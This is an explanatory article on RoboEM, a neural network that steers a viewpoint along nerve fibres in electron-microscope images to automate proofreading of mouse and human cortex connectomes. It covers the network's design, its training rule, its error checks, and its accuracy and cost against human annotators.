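# RoboEM: automated tracing of nerve fibres for connectomics

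## What problem was RoboEM built to solve?

RoboEM is a neural network that follows nerve fibres through three-dimensional electron-microscope images of brain tissue. It is a tool for connectomics, the branch of neuroscience that maps the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses through which they pass signals to each other. Software now does most of the work of turning images into such a map, called a connectome, but it makes mistakes that people have had to fix by hand. This can take thousands of hours for a piece of cortex less than a tenth of a millimetre across. Schmidt, Motta and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt built RoboEM to automate these corrections, and described it in *Nature Methods* in 2024.

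A neuron has a cell body, an axon that carries signals away from it, and several branching dendrites that receive signals. Axons and dendrites are both called neurites. In the cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, most excitatory axons (those that make their target neurons more likely to fire) preferentially form synapses on spines. A spine is a small protrusion on a dendrite, made up of a knob (the spine head) on a thin stalk (the spine neck).

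### Why it takes an electron microscope

A cubic millimetre of cortex contains 4 kilometres of axon and 400 metres of dendrite, according to early estimates cited in *Dense connectomic reconstruction in layer 4 of the somatosensory cortex* (Motta, Berning and colleagues, 2019). These fibres can be as thin as 50 to 100 nanometres, according to the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research's *Deep inside the brain* (2019). A conventional light microscope resolves 200 to 300 nanometres at best, and typically about 1,000 along its line of sight. If every neurite were stained, neighbouring ones would blur together. Light microscopists avoided this by staining very few cells, which shows the shape of a neuron but leaves out nearly all the cells it connects to.

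An electron microscope resolves details of a few nanometres. Heavy-metal stains darken all the membranes in the tissue, along with the packets of transmitter that mark a synapse, so the images contain every neurite and every chemical synapse. For a long time no other method could do this. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) have since done it with an ordinary light microscope, in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*. They swell the tissue about 16-fold in a gel, which lets the microscope separate structures about 20 nanometres apart. Their images still need much the same software, and RoboEM's tests all use electron microscopy.

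### From images to a wiring diagram

The 2019 reconstruction by Motta and colleagues is a good example of the steps because RoboEM's makers later tested their network on the same tissue. The tissue came from a 28-day-old mouse's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch.

First, a microscope scanned the face of a small block of tissue, a diamond knife shaved off a layer about 28 nanometres thick, and the microscope scanned the newly exposed face. After 3,420 rounds, the team had a stack of images covering about 62 × 95 × 93 micrometres, which software then aligned.

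The next step is segmentation, the automatic division of the volume into pieces that should each belong to one cell. A neural network marks where the cell membranes run, and a second algorithm turns each region between membranes into a segment. This is difficult because the stain that reveals synapses also darkens membranes inside the cell, such as those of mitochondria. Segmentation split the mouse volume into 15 million small fragments of neurons, with an average size of 0.03 cubic micrometres.

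Agglomeration joins small segments into larger ones. A classifier uses the border between each pair of touching segments to estimate how likely they are to belong to the same neurite, and the software joins the pairs with high scores. People then check the result against the images and correct the remaining errors, a step called proofreading.

The errors come in two kinds, splits and merges. Suppose the axon of neuron A makes six synapses on neuron B and, further along, four on neuron C. If the software breaks the axon between B and C, that is a split error. The map then lacks the connection from A to C, and the four synapses on C appear to come from a loose fragment that isn't attached to any neuron. If A's axon touches the axon of neuron D and the software joins the two, that is a merge error, and the map wrongly shows every target of D as a target of A as well.

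The damage an error does depends on where it occurs. Dorkenwald and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, checked 12 neurons that people had proofread. Along 18.7 millimetres of dendrite, they found three remaining splits, which together cut off 160 synapses, and three merges, which wrongly added 117. Along 3.6 millimetres of axon, two splits cut off only four synapses and one merge added nine.

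Merges are generally considered worse than splits. Celii, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics*, write of their "catastrophic effects" on studies of connectivity. Software that joins pieces more readily leaves fewer splits but makes more merges. *Automated synapse-level reconstruction of neural circuits in the larval zebrafish brain* describes accepting more splits to avoid merges, because proofreaders can resolve splits more easily. This choice leaves many broken axons in the map.

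### How much of an axon has to be right

Whether broken axons matter depends on the research question, because analyses differ in the length of error-free axon they need. Schmidt and colleagues rank analyses by this length, and the ranking explains much of RoboEM's purpose.

Studies of neighbouring synapses are among the easier connectomic analyses. If one axon contacts the same dendrite twice, a researcher can compare the sizes of the two synapses and look for signs of learning. This requires only about 10 micrometres of correctly traced axon, which software could already provide without human help.

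Studying an axon's properties requires tracing it for 30 to 50 micrometres, a stretch with roughly four to ten synapses. One such property is the share of its synapses that sit on spine heads, which can't be estimated from only two synapses. Motta and colleagues used this share to tell likely excitatory axons (at least half) from likely inhibitory ones (under a fifth). Synapses are sparser along axons in human cortex, so an axon there has to be traced at least twice as far without a break to give the same statistics as in a mouse. Schmidt and colleagues considered this middle range of lengths out of reach for full automation before RoboEM.

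A map of which neurons connect to which requires at least ten times the 10-micrometre stretch. Cortical axons run for millimetres to centimetres, and a single uncorrected break near the cell body removes everything beyond it from that neuron's reconstruction.

### The hours people spent

The first complete connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, was published in 1986. Researchers made it by labelling the cross-sections of neurons image by image, a method too slow for mammalian brains. Berning (2017), in *Computational methods in Connectomics*, estimates the time needed for one barrel, a cluster of a few thousand neurons in the part of a rodent's cortex that serves its whiskers. Imaging a block about 300 micrometres on a side would take roughly 1,000 hours, and outlining every neurite in it by hand would take about a million hours.

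Skeleton tracing was the first method to make annotation much faster. The annotator places points along the middle of a neurite instead of outlining it, which Staffler, Berning and colleagues (2017) put at about 50 times faster. Even so, a 2013 reconstruction in the mouse retina still took about 20,000 hours for 640 millimetres of neurite.

With SegEM, a set of programs that Berning and two colleagues published in 2015, people traced skeletons and software produced the outlines. Automatic segmentation produced fragments of fibres, and the skeletons showed which fragments to join. Berning reported that this took about a hundredth of the labour of fully manual work and a tenth of that of rival tools. But a person still had to trace every fibre, which took four to eight hours per millimetre and remained by far the slowest step.

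So the same group tried to make the tracing itself faster. Boergens, Berning and colleagues (2017) built webKnossos, a program that shows electron-microscope data in a web browser. Older viewers displayed three fixed planes at right angles, so an annotator following a slanted fibre had to keep re-centring the view and switching between planes. webKnossos added "flight mode", a single view from inside the tissue, facing along the fibre. In this method, called flight tracing, the annotator moves forward and steers with the mouse or keyboard to keep the fibre centred.

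To test flight mode, 26 trained students used webKnossos to trace 20 axons they had not seen before, half of them in flight mode and half in the old view. They averaged 1.5 millimetres an hour in flight mode and just under 1 in the old view. Previously published speeds ranged from 0.1 to 0.27 millimetres an hour. The team detected no increase in errors at the higher speed. Students made 5.3 serious errors per millimetre, such as wrong stops and missed branches, in flight mode and 7.5 in the old view.

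Boergens and colleagues thought this was probably about as fast as people could go. Saving more time would require using people only where the software had failed.

### Four thousand hours of queries

In Motta and colleagues' 2019 project, software produced the first version of the map and then searched it for places that looked wrong. Each of these places became a "query", a small task that sent one of 87 annotators to that spot in the tissue.

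One kind of query dealt with fibres that ended too soon. An axon should not stop in the middle of the volume, so an ending there suggests a split. The software placed the annotator at the ending, facing along the fibre, and the annotator flew on from there. When the flight reached another reconstructed piece of sufficient size, the program stopped it and joined the two pieces. The next query had already loaded in the background. An average query took 29 seconds of paid time. Annotators also handled spine heads that the software had failed to attach to a dendrite, tracing them back along the spine neck in the older three-plane view.

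The other kind of query dealt with crossings. When software wrongly joins two axons that touch, the result tends to look like an X, which the team called a chiasma. To find these, the team counted how many times an axon passed through the surface of a small sphere centred on a point along it. A plain stretch of fibre gives two and an ordinary branch gives three, so anything above three is suspicious. The annotator started on one arm of the X, facing inwards, and followed the fibre to the arm where it really continued. Annotators' mistakes in the ending queries could create new crossings, and the team repeated the search for endings and crossings eight times.

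| Problem | Number of places | Work hours |
|---|---|---|
| Axon ends too soon | 242,271 | 1,978 |
| Possible false crossing (chiasma) | 55,161 | 1,132 |
| Spine head without a dendrite | 98,221 | about 900 |

The reconstruction took a total of 3,981 hours for 2.69 metres of neurite. Motta and colleagues put that at about 25 times faster than the previous dense reconstruction in mammalian cortex, but it still required a lot of manual tracing. The average ending query covered 5.5 micrometres, which adds up to about 1.3 metres of manual tracing for 1.79 metres of axon, though some queries probably covered the same gap from both sides. The automated reconstruction must therefore have left the axons fragmented.

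The result also contained errors. In ten randomly chosen axons, the team found 12.8 errors per millimetre, or about one every 80 micrometres. That is accurate enough for studying the properties of axons, but not for a neuron-to-neuron map. A cubic millimetre of cortex, still a tiny part of a mouse brain, holds nearly 2,000 times as much tissue and would take more than seven million hours at the same speed.

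### Why better segmentation did not end proofreading

An alternative is software that makes fewer mistakes in the first place. *High-precision automated reconstruction of neurons with flood-filling networks* (Januszewski et al., 2018) introduced the leading candidate, Google's flood-filling network (FFN). Earlier methods marked membranes throughout the volume and then divided it up. An FFN starts from a point inside one neuron and works outward, repeatedly revising and extending its estimate of where that neuron lies. In zebra finch tissue, it traced neurons for an average of 1.1 millimetres without an error and wrongly merged neurons only four times in 97 millimetres. That was about ten times better than earlier methods on the same data, although it needed much more computing.

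Schmidt and colleagues argue that the figure of 1.1 millimetres, though higher than anything the annotators in Frankfurt achieved, can't be applied to axons. Tests that start from cell bodies in a small volume mostly measure dendrites, which are about three times as wide as axons and much easier to follow. Such tests would leave out most of the wiring in the mouse volume, where about 97% of neurite length had no connection to a cell body inside the block. When Schmidt and colleagues picked axons at random in an FFN segmentation of human cortex, they counted 65 splits per millimetre, or one about every 15 micrometres. That count seems to me the stronger evidence for anyone who wants a complete map.

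 Those random axons are what a dense reconstruction consists of.

Large projects therefore still rely on human proofreaders. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports that 29 experts worked for three years, an estimated 44 person-years in total, to proofread the automatic segmentation of a male fruit fly's nervous system. Such projects also direct proofreaders to likely errors. In the "focused proofreading" that *Autoproof* (2025) describes, software proposes pairs of segments that it almost joined, and a person accepts or rejects each pair.

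In the Frankfurt queries, a person had to follow a fibre rather than answer yes or no. The person started at a known point, facing a known direction, and had to stay on the fibre until it led somewhere. Schmidt and colleagues saw a likeness to keeping a self-driving car on the road, and set out to train a neural network to do the steering.

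## How does RoboEM steer along a nerve fibre?

Much like the annotators in flight mode, RoboEM moves forward in short steps and adjusts its course at each one. This produces a line of points along the middle of the fibre.

### One step of the loop

RoboEM starts each step by extracting a small block of image data around its current position. The block measures 96 × 96 × 16 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), which for axons covers about 1 × 1 × 0.7 micrometres. RoboEM aligns the block so that its short side points in the direction of travel. The block's voxels then rarely line up with the original ones, so RoboEM estimates the brightness of each from the original voxels around it.

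The current position is in the fourth of the 16 planes, so the view extends roughly half a micrometre ahead and much less behind. Schmidt and colleagues found that this asymmetry helped at swellings along axons, where the network has to find the thin exit on the far side.

The block then goes into a convolutional neural network, which detects patterns by sliding small filters across an image. Seven convolutional layers pick out features, and the remaining layers reduce them to three numbers. Two are steering commands that set how sharply to turn left or right and up or down. The third is an estimate of the distance to the membrane straight ahead. It helps the network learn but doesn't steer the flight.

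Finally, the software moves the viewpoint a short way along the predicted curve, turns it to the new direction and cuts out the next block. In the first mouse dataset, each step along a straight stretch is 11.24 nanometres, the width of one voxel, so a micrometre takes about 90 steps. Steps are shorter in bends because the outer edge of the view swings further than its centre and would otherwise skip parts of the image. These settings are cautious, since steps up to five times as long gave the same accuracy.

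RoboEM's network turns the image directly into a steering command, without marking membranes or dividing the tissue into segments. This idea came from self-driving cars.

### From roads to axons

Researchers were already training neural networks to steer vehicles in the 1980s. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its input was a video image of 30 × 32 pixels and a coarse map of laser-measured distances, and its output was one of 45 turns from sharp left to sharp right. After training on 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, it drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

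RoboEM's design started from a network by the chipmaker Nvidia. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) used about 72 hours of human driving to train a convolutional network that turned the view from one front-facing camera into a steering command. They expressed the command as 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn. On a straight road r is infinite and can't serve as a training target, but 1/r is zero, and it changes smoothly from negative for left turns to positive for right turns.

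The curvature of the path is 1/r. A car needs only one curvature because it can't steer up or down, whereas a viewpoint inside brain tissue needs two. It also needs a definition of "left" and "up", since a fibre has no ground or horizon.

### The Bishop frame

RoboEM represents its orientation with three arrows that travel with the viewpoint, each of length one and at right angles to the other two. **t** points in the direction of flight, while **n₁** and **n₂** point sideways and span the plane of the view. Together they form a Bishop frame, named after the mathematician Richard Bishop, who described it in 1975.

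The two steering commands, k₁ and k₂, are the rates at which the path bends towards **n₁** and **n₂**. If **γ** is the viewpoint's position and ℓ is the distance it has travelled, four equations describe the flight:

| Equation | What it means |
|---|---|
| d**γ**/dℓ = **t** | The viewpoint moves in the direction it faces |
| d**t**/dℓ = k₁**n₁** + k₂**n₂** = **k** | Its direction turns sideways, by the curvature vector **k** |
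| d**n₁**/dℓ = −k₁**t** | **n₁** tilts just enough to stay at right angles to **t** |
| d**n₂**/dℓ = −k₂**t** | **n₂** does the same |

The last two equations have no term that turns **n₁** towards **n₂**, so the view never rolls around the direction of flight. Given the starting position and orientation, k₁ and k₂ determine the whole path.

The more traditional choice, the Frenet frame, points its first sideways arrow in whichever direction the curve is bending. This fails on a straight stretch, which has no bend, and in an S-shaped stretch the arrow flips to the opposite side where the bend reverses. The view would therefore swing around needlessly along an axon that runs nearly straight with slight wobbles. In a Bishop frame, k₁ and k₂ are both zero on a straight stretch, and the arrows move forward unchanged. Bishop, Farmer and Shuttleworth (2001), in *Proseminar Recap of "Bishop Coastr"*,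 presented the frame as a way to "ride" along any curve in space and suggested using it to control virtual cameras, which is more or less what RoboEM's viewpoint is.

### Why perfect examples are not enough

Schmidt and colleagues found that such a network steered poorly when it was trained on blocks cut along the centreline of a fibre that a person had traced, each labelled with the correct curvature. During a flight, each block depends on where the earlier steps have taken the viewpoint. A slightly wrong turn moves the viewpoint off centre, where the image looks unlike anything in the training set. The next prediction is then likely to be worse, and the errors accumulate until the viewpoint leaves the fibre.

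Road-following networks had the same problem. Pomerleau wrote in 1989 that a network must also learn from examples of how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) deals with learners that copy an expert's continuous commands, such as curvatures. It proves that in some tasks, any smooth, deterministic learner trained only on the expert's own runs makes errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even in systems where disturbances would die out by themselves. Simple copying does work if the examples are spread widely enough around the expert's path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding random noise to the expert's actions during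 some of the recordings can be enough to prevent this growth, without going back to the expert for corrections.

These results concern worst cases and simulated robots, so they don't predict how often RoboEM would leave an axon. But they support its designers' decision to train it from off-centre positions. A 50-micrometre trace takes about 4,500 steps, so small errors have many chances to grow.

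Bojarski and colleagues added views from cameras on the left and right of the car, and shifted and rotated the images further by computer. They paired each altered image with the command that would bring the car back on course in two seconds. The shifted images were somewhat distorted, because a flat photograph doesn't record how far away things are. RoboEM avoids this distortion because an electron-microscope stack is three-dimensional, so the software can cut out a true view from any position and angle. Its developers still had to work out the correct steering command for each view.

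### The corrective rule

Schmidt and colleagues calculate the command with this rule:

**k′** = P( (2/s²) [**Γ** + s**T**] + **k** )

- **k′** is the curvature vector that the network should learn to predict from its off-centre position.
- **k** is the curvature vector of the centreline at the point nearest to the viewpoint.
- **Γ** is the offset, an arrow from the viewpoint to that nearest point.
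- **T** is the direction of the centreline minus the direction of the viewpoint.
- s is the distance over which the viewpoint should return to the centreline. The team set it to the distance to the membrane straight ahead.
- P is a projection that keeps only the part of the result lying in the viewpoint's own sideways plane, spanned by its **n₁** and **n₂**.

The rule comes from treating both paths as parabolas over a short distance. After a distance s, the gap between the centreline and the viewpoint is about **Γ** + s**T** + (s²/2)(**k** − **k′**). Steering can change only **k′**, and only sideways. Setting the sideways part of the gap to zero and solving for **k′** gives the rule.

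Suppose the fibre is straight at this point, so **k** is zero, and the viewpoint is flying parallel to it, so **T** is also zero. The viewpoint is 0.1 micrometres off centre, and the membrane is 0.5 micrometres ahead, where the fibre starts to bend. The rule gives a curvature of 2/0.5² × 0.1 = 0.8 per micrometre towards the centre, which is a turn with a radius of 1.25 micrometres. If the viewpoint held that turn for 0.5 micrometres, it would move sideways by ½ × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.1 micrometres and reach the centre.

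It would also cross the centreline at an angle of more than 20 degrees and head for the opposite wall. Reapplying the rule at every step prevents this. Once the viewpoint starts to point towards the centre, **T** is no longer zero and works against the turn, so the steering weakens and then reverses. If s stayed at 0.5 micrometres, about half the gap would remain after 0.5 micrometres and about 7% after one micrometre. The viewpoint would then overshoot by only about 4% of the original gap.

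Because s depends on the distance to the membrane, corrections are stronger in thin fibres. In a straight fibre 0.2 micrometres wide, a viewpoint in the middle pointing 20 degrees off course would hit the membrane after 0.29 micrometres if it kept going straight, and the rule gives a curvature of 2.3 per micrometre. In a fibre half as wide, the membrane is half as far away and the curvature doubles. Schmidt and colleagues also tried a fixed value of s, which worked less well.

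The rule is used only in training because it requires the true centreline, which nobody knows for a new fibre. During a flight, the network has to estimate the right curvature from the image alone.

### What the network learned from

For the first mouse dataset, the block that Motta and colleagues had reconstructed with human help, the training set was just 14 axons totalling 1.2 millimetres in length. Student annotators traced them, and software fitted smooth curves through the traced points. To find the membrane, the team combined the automatic segments belonging to each axon into a mask of its volume, which they used only in training.

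Training on this small set of axons adjusted the network up to 700,000 times, using 128 examples each time, or about 90 million in total. The axons could supply so many examples because each point on a centreline can provide many off-centre positions and directions. The software can also rotate or flip each block around the direction of flight, as long as it changes k₁ and k₂ to match.

The other datasets needed training of their own:

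| Dataset | Training material |
|---|---|
| First mouse dataset | 14 axons, 1.2 mm |
| Second mouse dataset, axons | 10 axons, 21 mm |
| Second mouse dataset, spine necks | About 1,000 spines, 2 mm |
| Human cortex | 5 axons, 1.25 mm, starting from the network trained on the second mouse dataset |

A laboratory with a new dataset should therefore expect to trace some axons by hand first, though this is little work compared with the thousands of hours that RoboEM is meant to replace. The axon network for the first mouse dataset also traced spine necks in that dataset without separate training.

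The team chose between versions of the network by running each one along 13 other axons from the first dataset. Whenever the viewpoint strayed too far from the centreline, the software put it back and counted two errors, a merge for entering the wrong fibre and a split for leaving the right one.

Turning the view by a random angle around the direction of flight after every step improved this score by an average of 33%, with a range of 12 to 52% across comparisons. The steering commands turn with the view, so the rotation doesn't itself change the path, but it does change the image that the network receives. Consecutive blocks are otherwise almost identical, so a misleading pattern can push the steering the same way many times in a row. The rotation makes such errors more likely to cancel out and adds negligible computation.

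### Checking a trace

RoboEM's network returns a steering command for every block, even after the viewpoint has crossed a blurred membrane into a neighbouring cell. It cannot stop and look around, as a person who lost the fibre could, so the software needs other ways to detect mistakes.

RoboEM's main safeguard is to retrace its route in the opposite direction. After following an axon from a loose end to another piece, the software turns the viewpoint round and traces back. The join counts only if the second trace confirms the first. This works because many mistakes don't recur in reverse. A viewpoint that drifts out of a thin axon into a thick neighbour will probably stay in the neighbour on the way back, rather than turn into the thin axon at the exact spot where it left. The check is weaker where a defect in the images makes the wrong route look right from both directions. In the second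 mouse dataset and the human one, the software also considered what type of cell part each piece appeared to be before joining them.

The other safeguard is an estimate of how uncertain the steering is. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's internal values, here half of them, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but RoboEM can leave it on and process the same block 128 times, with a different random selection each time. Wider variation among the predictions suggests less reliable steering. The uncertainty score is the spread of the predicted curvatures, measured in the direction in which they vary most, divided by their average size. The repeats add less than 2% to the computing because the convolutional layers come before the dropout layer and have to run only once.

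Researchers can use the score to decide which joins to accept. A trace receives the score of its most uncertain step. A confirmed trace has two such scores, one for each direction, and the software keeps the lower one. Accepting only the most certain traces leaves more splits in the map but adds fewer merges.

RoboEM uses the same uncertainty score to choose a starting direction at spine heads, where the neck could leave from any side, unlike at the broken end of an axon, where the existing piece shows which way to fly. It tests 256 directions spread evenly around the starting point, with 128 dropout runs for each. It averages each direction's score with those of neighbouring directions to reduce the effect of chance low values, then starts where the uncertainty is lowest. In the second mouse dataset, it also tried the most certain direction more than 110 degrees away from the first.

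### How flood-filling differs

Google's FFN also builds each step on the one before, but it fills the neuron's volume, whereas RoboEM draws a line through it.

*Flood-Filling Networks* (Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that takes in a block of 33 × 33 × 17 voxels and a mask recording how likely each voxel is to belong to the neuron. The network updates the probability for every voxel in the block. The software then checks the mask a few voxels away on each of the six sides of the current position. If the highest probability on a side is at least 0.9, the software adds that spot to a queue of places to visit. It finishes tracing the neuron when the queue is empty.

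An FFN therefore recovers a neuron's full shape, and it can follow every branch because each one adds places to the queue. RoboEM's line has no thickness and no branches. The team had hoped that unsteady steering would reveal branch points, as it might at a road junction, but dropped the idea because it didn't work well enough in brain tissue. So RoboEM relies on another program to supply the pieces of neuron it joins.

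The two methods also differ where the image is unclear. An FFN stops if no voxel on any side reaches the threshold. The 2016 version had an extra rule that favoured splits over merges, which was that once a voxel's probability had fallen below 0.5, later visits could not raise it again. RoboEM has no such threshold and carries a direction from one step to the next, which Schmidt and colleagues call "growth inertia". They suggest that RoboEM may also learn something about the typical shape of axons, and that this and the inertia together allowed it to repair breaks left by volume-based methods. The explanation is plausible, since a fibre that becomes hard to see for a short stretch usually continues in roughly the same direction. But inertia can also carry the viewpoint past the true end of a fibre, so the backward check matters more for RoboEM than it would for a method that stops where the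 image is unclear.

### Who can use it

Schmidt and colleagues published RoboEM's source code with their paper, but the licence allows only academic and not-for-profit research, so a company would need separate permission. The trained weights for the first mouse dataset come with the paper on the same terms. Researchers have to request the weights for the second mouse dataset and the human dataset, so that the team can monitor how people use them. The microscope images and the training data for the second mouse dataset are public.

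## How much human proofreading does it replace, and what does that save?

In the first mouse dataset, annotators had spent about 4,000 hours answering queries at loose axon ends, suspicious crossings and unattached spine heads. To compare RoboEM with the annotators, Schmidt and colleagues ran it on the same kinds of queries and inspected the resulting traces by eye.

### RoboEM against the annotators

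| Query | Number tested | Solved by RoboEM | Solved by people | RoboEM added an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon ends too soon | 90 | 76% | 74% | 4% |
| Possible false crossing | 100 | 78% | 94% | 1% |

On loose ends, RoboEM and the annotators did about equally well, differing by two percentage points, or about two of 90 queries. At crossings, the annotators did clearly better, and the 16-point gap over 100 queries is too large to attribute to chance.

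In about a fifth of the queries of each kind, RoboEM neither found the right continuation nor added an error. These are presumably the traces that failed the backward check. This does little harm at a loose end, because the axon is no more broken than before, but at a crossing it may leave two different axons joined, which is usually a worse mistake than a broken axon.

The queries suit RoboEM because they are short, about 5.5 micrometres on average for the loose ends, and only require it to bridge a gap. On the longer axons that the team used to choose between versions of the network, the best version made 17 errors per millimetre. Each loss of the fibre counts as two errors, so it lost the fibre about once every 120 micrometres. RoboEM would therefore be a poor way to trace a long axon from end to end without checks.

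When it runs many queries in parallel, RoboEM traces roughly 160 millimetres of nerve fibre an hour, about a hundred times as fast as a student tracing in flight mode.

### Three maps of the same tissue

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether the finished map is good enough for a neuroscientist to use, which a score on queries doesn't measure. They ran the same analyses on three versions of the 2019 connectome: the uncorrected automatic reconstruction, the version with 4,000 hours of human corrections, and the automatic reconstruction with RoboEM's corrections.

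| Analysis | Automatic only | Corrected by people | Corrected by RoboEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired synapses that learning could have strengthened (upper bound) | 11–20% | 16–20% | 13–19% |
| Spines per micrometre of apical dendrite | 0.9 ± 0.4 | 1.3 ± 0.6 | 1.2 ± 0.5 |
| Excitatory share of axons | 75% | 87% | 84% |

The paired-synapse analysis needed almost no correction, as the overlapping ranges show. It looks for pairs of synapses from one axon onto one dendrite that are both large and similar in size, a pattern that learning should produce. *Analysis of Cortical Connectomes* (Motta, 2023), a doctoral thesis by one of RoboEM's makers, cites a songbird brain study in which proofread and fully automatic reconstructions also gave similar results on this question.

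Spine counts did need correction, because a spine head that the software fails to attach to its dendrite is missing from that dendrite's count. The 2019 study identified the dendrites of interneurons, which are mostly inhibitory, by their low spine density (under 0.4 per micrometre), so other dendrites can be mistaken for them if too many spines are missed.

The share of excitatory axons also needed correction. In both cases, RoboEM closed about three quarters of the gap between the automatic map and the human-corrected one.

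The last comparison tested whether inhibitory axons prefer certain targets. In the automatic map, the p-value (the probability of a pattern at least this strong arising by chance) was 0.010 for a preference for apical dendrites and 0.036 for smooth dendrites, which have few spines. The values were about 0.0003 and 0.002 after human correction, and about 0.00002 and 0.0007 after RoboEM's corrections. Schmidt and colleagues describe the preference as undetectable in the automatic map. That is a little overstated, since many researchers would count any p-value under 0.05 as significant, but the evidence was much clearer after either set of corrections.

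These comparisons use the human-corrected map as the standard, which still had 12.8 errors per millimetre of axon. RoboEM's 84% is close to the excitatory share found with human proofreading, but nobody knows the true share in this block of tissue, so both figures could be inaccurate.

The automatic map was also a weak starting point by later standards. Motta reports that its expected run length, a measure of how far an axon continues without an error, was about 8 micrometres. Later automatic methods by Motta, Schmidt and others reached about 130 micrometres in the same tissue. A laboratory that repeated the project with those methods would have far fewer errors to correct, whether people or RoboEM corrected them.

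Motta also describes a way to avoid some corrections. Researchers can measure the software's error rates on a small test volume, then allow for those errors when they calculate a statistic for the whole dataset. Motta and colleagues did this when they compared mouse, macaque and human cortex. The method works for averages, such as the share of synapses on spines, though the estimates are less certain. Researchers can't use it to find which neuron a broken axon belongs to.

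### Larger datasets

The first mouse dataset is small, and its microscope was too slow for much bigger volumes. Schmidt and colleagues therefore also tested RoboEM on blocks 150 micrometres on a side from two larger datasets, one from mouse cortex and one from human cortex. Both were imaged with a faster method, in which a machine collects thin slices on tape and a microscope scans them with many beams at once. Google's FFN had already segmented the human block.

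| Tissue | Splits per mm | Merges per mm | Average distance between splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | 42.7 → 6.0 | 3.3 → 4.5 | 23 → 167 µm |
| Human cortex, FFN segmentation | 65 → 28 | 1.7 → 3.1 | 15 → 36 µm |

In the mouse block, RoboEM repaired 86% of the splits and introduced about one new merge for every 30 splits it repaired. In the human block, it repaired 57% and introduced one new merge for every 26.

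Studying the properties of axons takes 30 to 50 micrometres of unbroken fibre, and the mouse traces are long enough for that. Schmidt and colleagues consider the human traces long enough too. That seems generous, since the human traces reach only 36 micrometres, near the bottom of the range, and studying human axons takes at least twice the length needed for mouse axons.

A looser agglomeration setting also reduces splits but causes more merges, so fewer splits alone would not prove that RoboEM is better than the agglomeration software it corrects. A fairer test compares the two methods at the same merge rate. For this test, the team accepted only RoboEM's most certain joins, as many as it could without exceeding the agglomeration software's merge rate at a looser setting.

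In the mouse block, at 3.9 merges per millimetre, RoboEM repaired 79% of the splits and the looser agglomeration repaired 25%. RoboEM therefore repaired 3.1 times as many and left 9.0 splits per millimetre, compared with 31.9 for the looser agglomeration. In the human block, at 1.7 merges per millimetre, RoboEM repaired 28% of the splits, while moving from a stricter to a looser version of the FFN agglomeration repaired 8%. The ratio of 3.5 is slightly better than in the mouse, but RoboEM repaired a much smaller share of the splits, leaving 72% of them.

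RoboEM's best result was on spines. Schmidt and colleagues tested it on 91 spine heads in another part of the mouse dataset. It attached 85 to the correct dendrite and three to the wrong one, and left three unattached, including one that a person couldn't attach either. The share of attachable spine heads on the correct dendrite rose from 70% to 94%. In the 2019 project, 900 hours of human work had brought the equivalent figure to 88.6%, though in different tissue and with older software.

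### How firm the numbers are

Each of the larger axon tests used only five axons, with a total length of 1.7 millimetres in the mouse and 1.4 in the human tissue. All five came from a single box 1.5 micrometres on a side. Multiplying the rates by these lengths shows how few errors they represent:

| Tissue | Splits | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | about 73 → 10 | about 6 → 8 |
| Human cortex | about 91 → 39 | about 2 → 4 |

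The fall in splits is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact rates are less certain. If errors occur independently, ten errors over 1.7 millimetres are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 11 per millimetre. Merges rose by roughly two errors in each tissue, which is too few to determine how many merges RoboEM would add to a large map.

The team counted a split only where a piece overlapped the true axon by more than 2.5 micrometres, because tiny fragments along thin stretches would otherwise have dominated the total. The pieces above this threshold covered about 90% of the axons' length, so the split count excluded about a tenth of that length.

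The team counted merge errors more strictly for RoboEM than for the earlier software. A merge joins two neurites, so each merge that was there before RoboEM ran counted as half an error per neurite. Each merge that RoboEM added counted as a full error, because RoboEM had run only on pieces that overlapped the test axons, and a run on the whole block would also have sent traces into those axons from outside.

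Schmidt and colleagues attributed 86 to 92% of the remaining merges to the earlier segmentation or agglomeration. Yet the table shows that merges in the human block nearly doubled after RoboEM's corrections. This is probably because RoboEM can correctly join an axon to a piece that already contains a merge, so the repaired axon includes that merge too. If so, repairing splits makes old merges more harmful, because each one affects a longer stretch of axon.

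At least 83% of the major merges occurred near a misalignment, a blemish or a missing slice in the images, so better slicing and alignment might remove more of them than better steering would.

In the larger datasets, the team also used RoboEM only to continue loose ends, not to resolve crossings, so it could not undo those merges. Its ability to correct merges, the part of proofreading where people had outperformed it, has therefore been measured only in the small mouse dataset.

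The team picked test axons at random instead of following them outward from cell bodies, which made the tests harder than usual in one respect. For the same FFN segmentation of human cortex, split and merge rates were four to five times lower when axons were followed from cell bodies. Differences in error rates between RoboEM and other methods may therefore partly reflect how the test axons were chosen.

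### What the 400-fold saving covers

Schmidt and colleagues estimate that correcting errors with RoboEM costs about a 400th as much as correcting them by hand. They compared the price of RoboEM's computing with annotators' pay for the 4,000 hours of work on the first mouse dataset. RoboEM's corrections therefore cost about as much as ten hours of an annotator's time.

Motta puts the cost of annotators at 10 euros an hour. At that rate, the human corrections cost about 40,000 euros and RoboEM's about 100 euros, a ratio of about 400. At 20 euros an hour, the ratio would be about 800.

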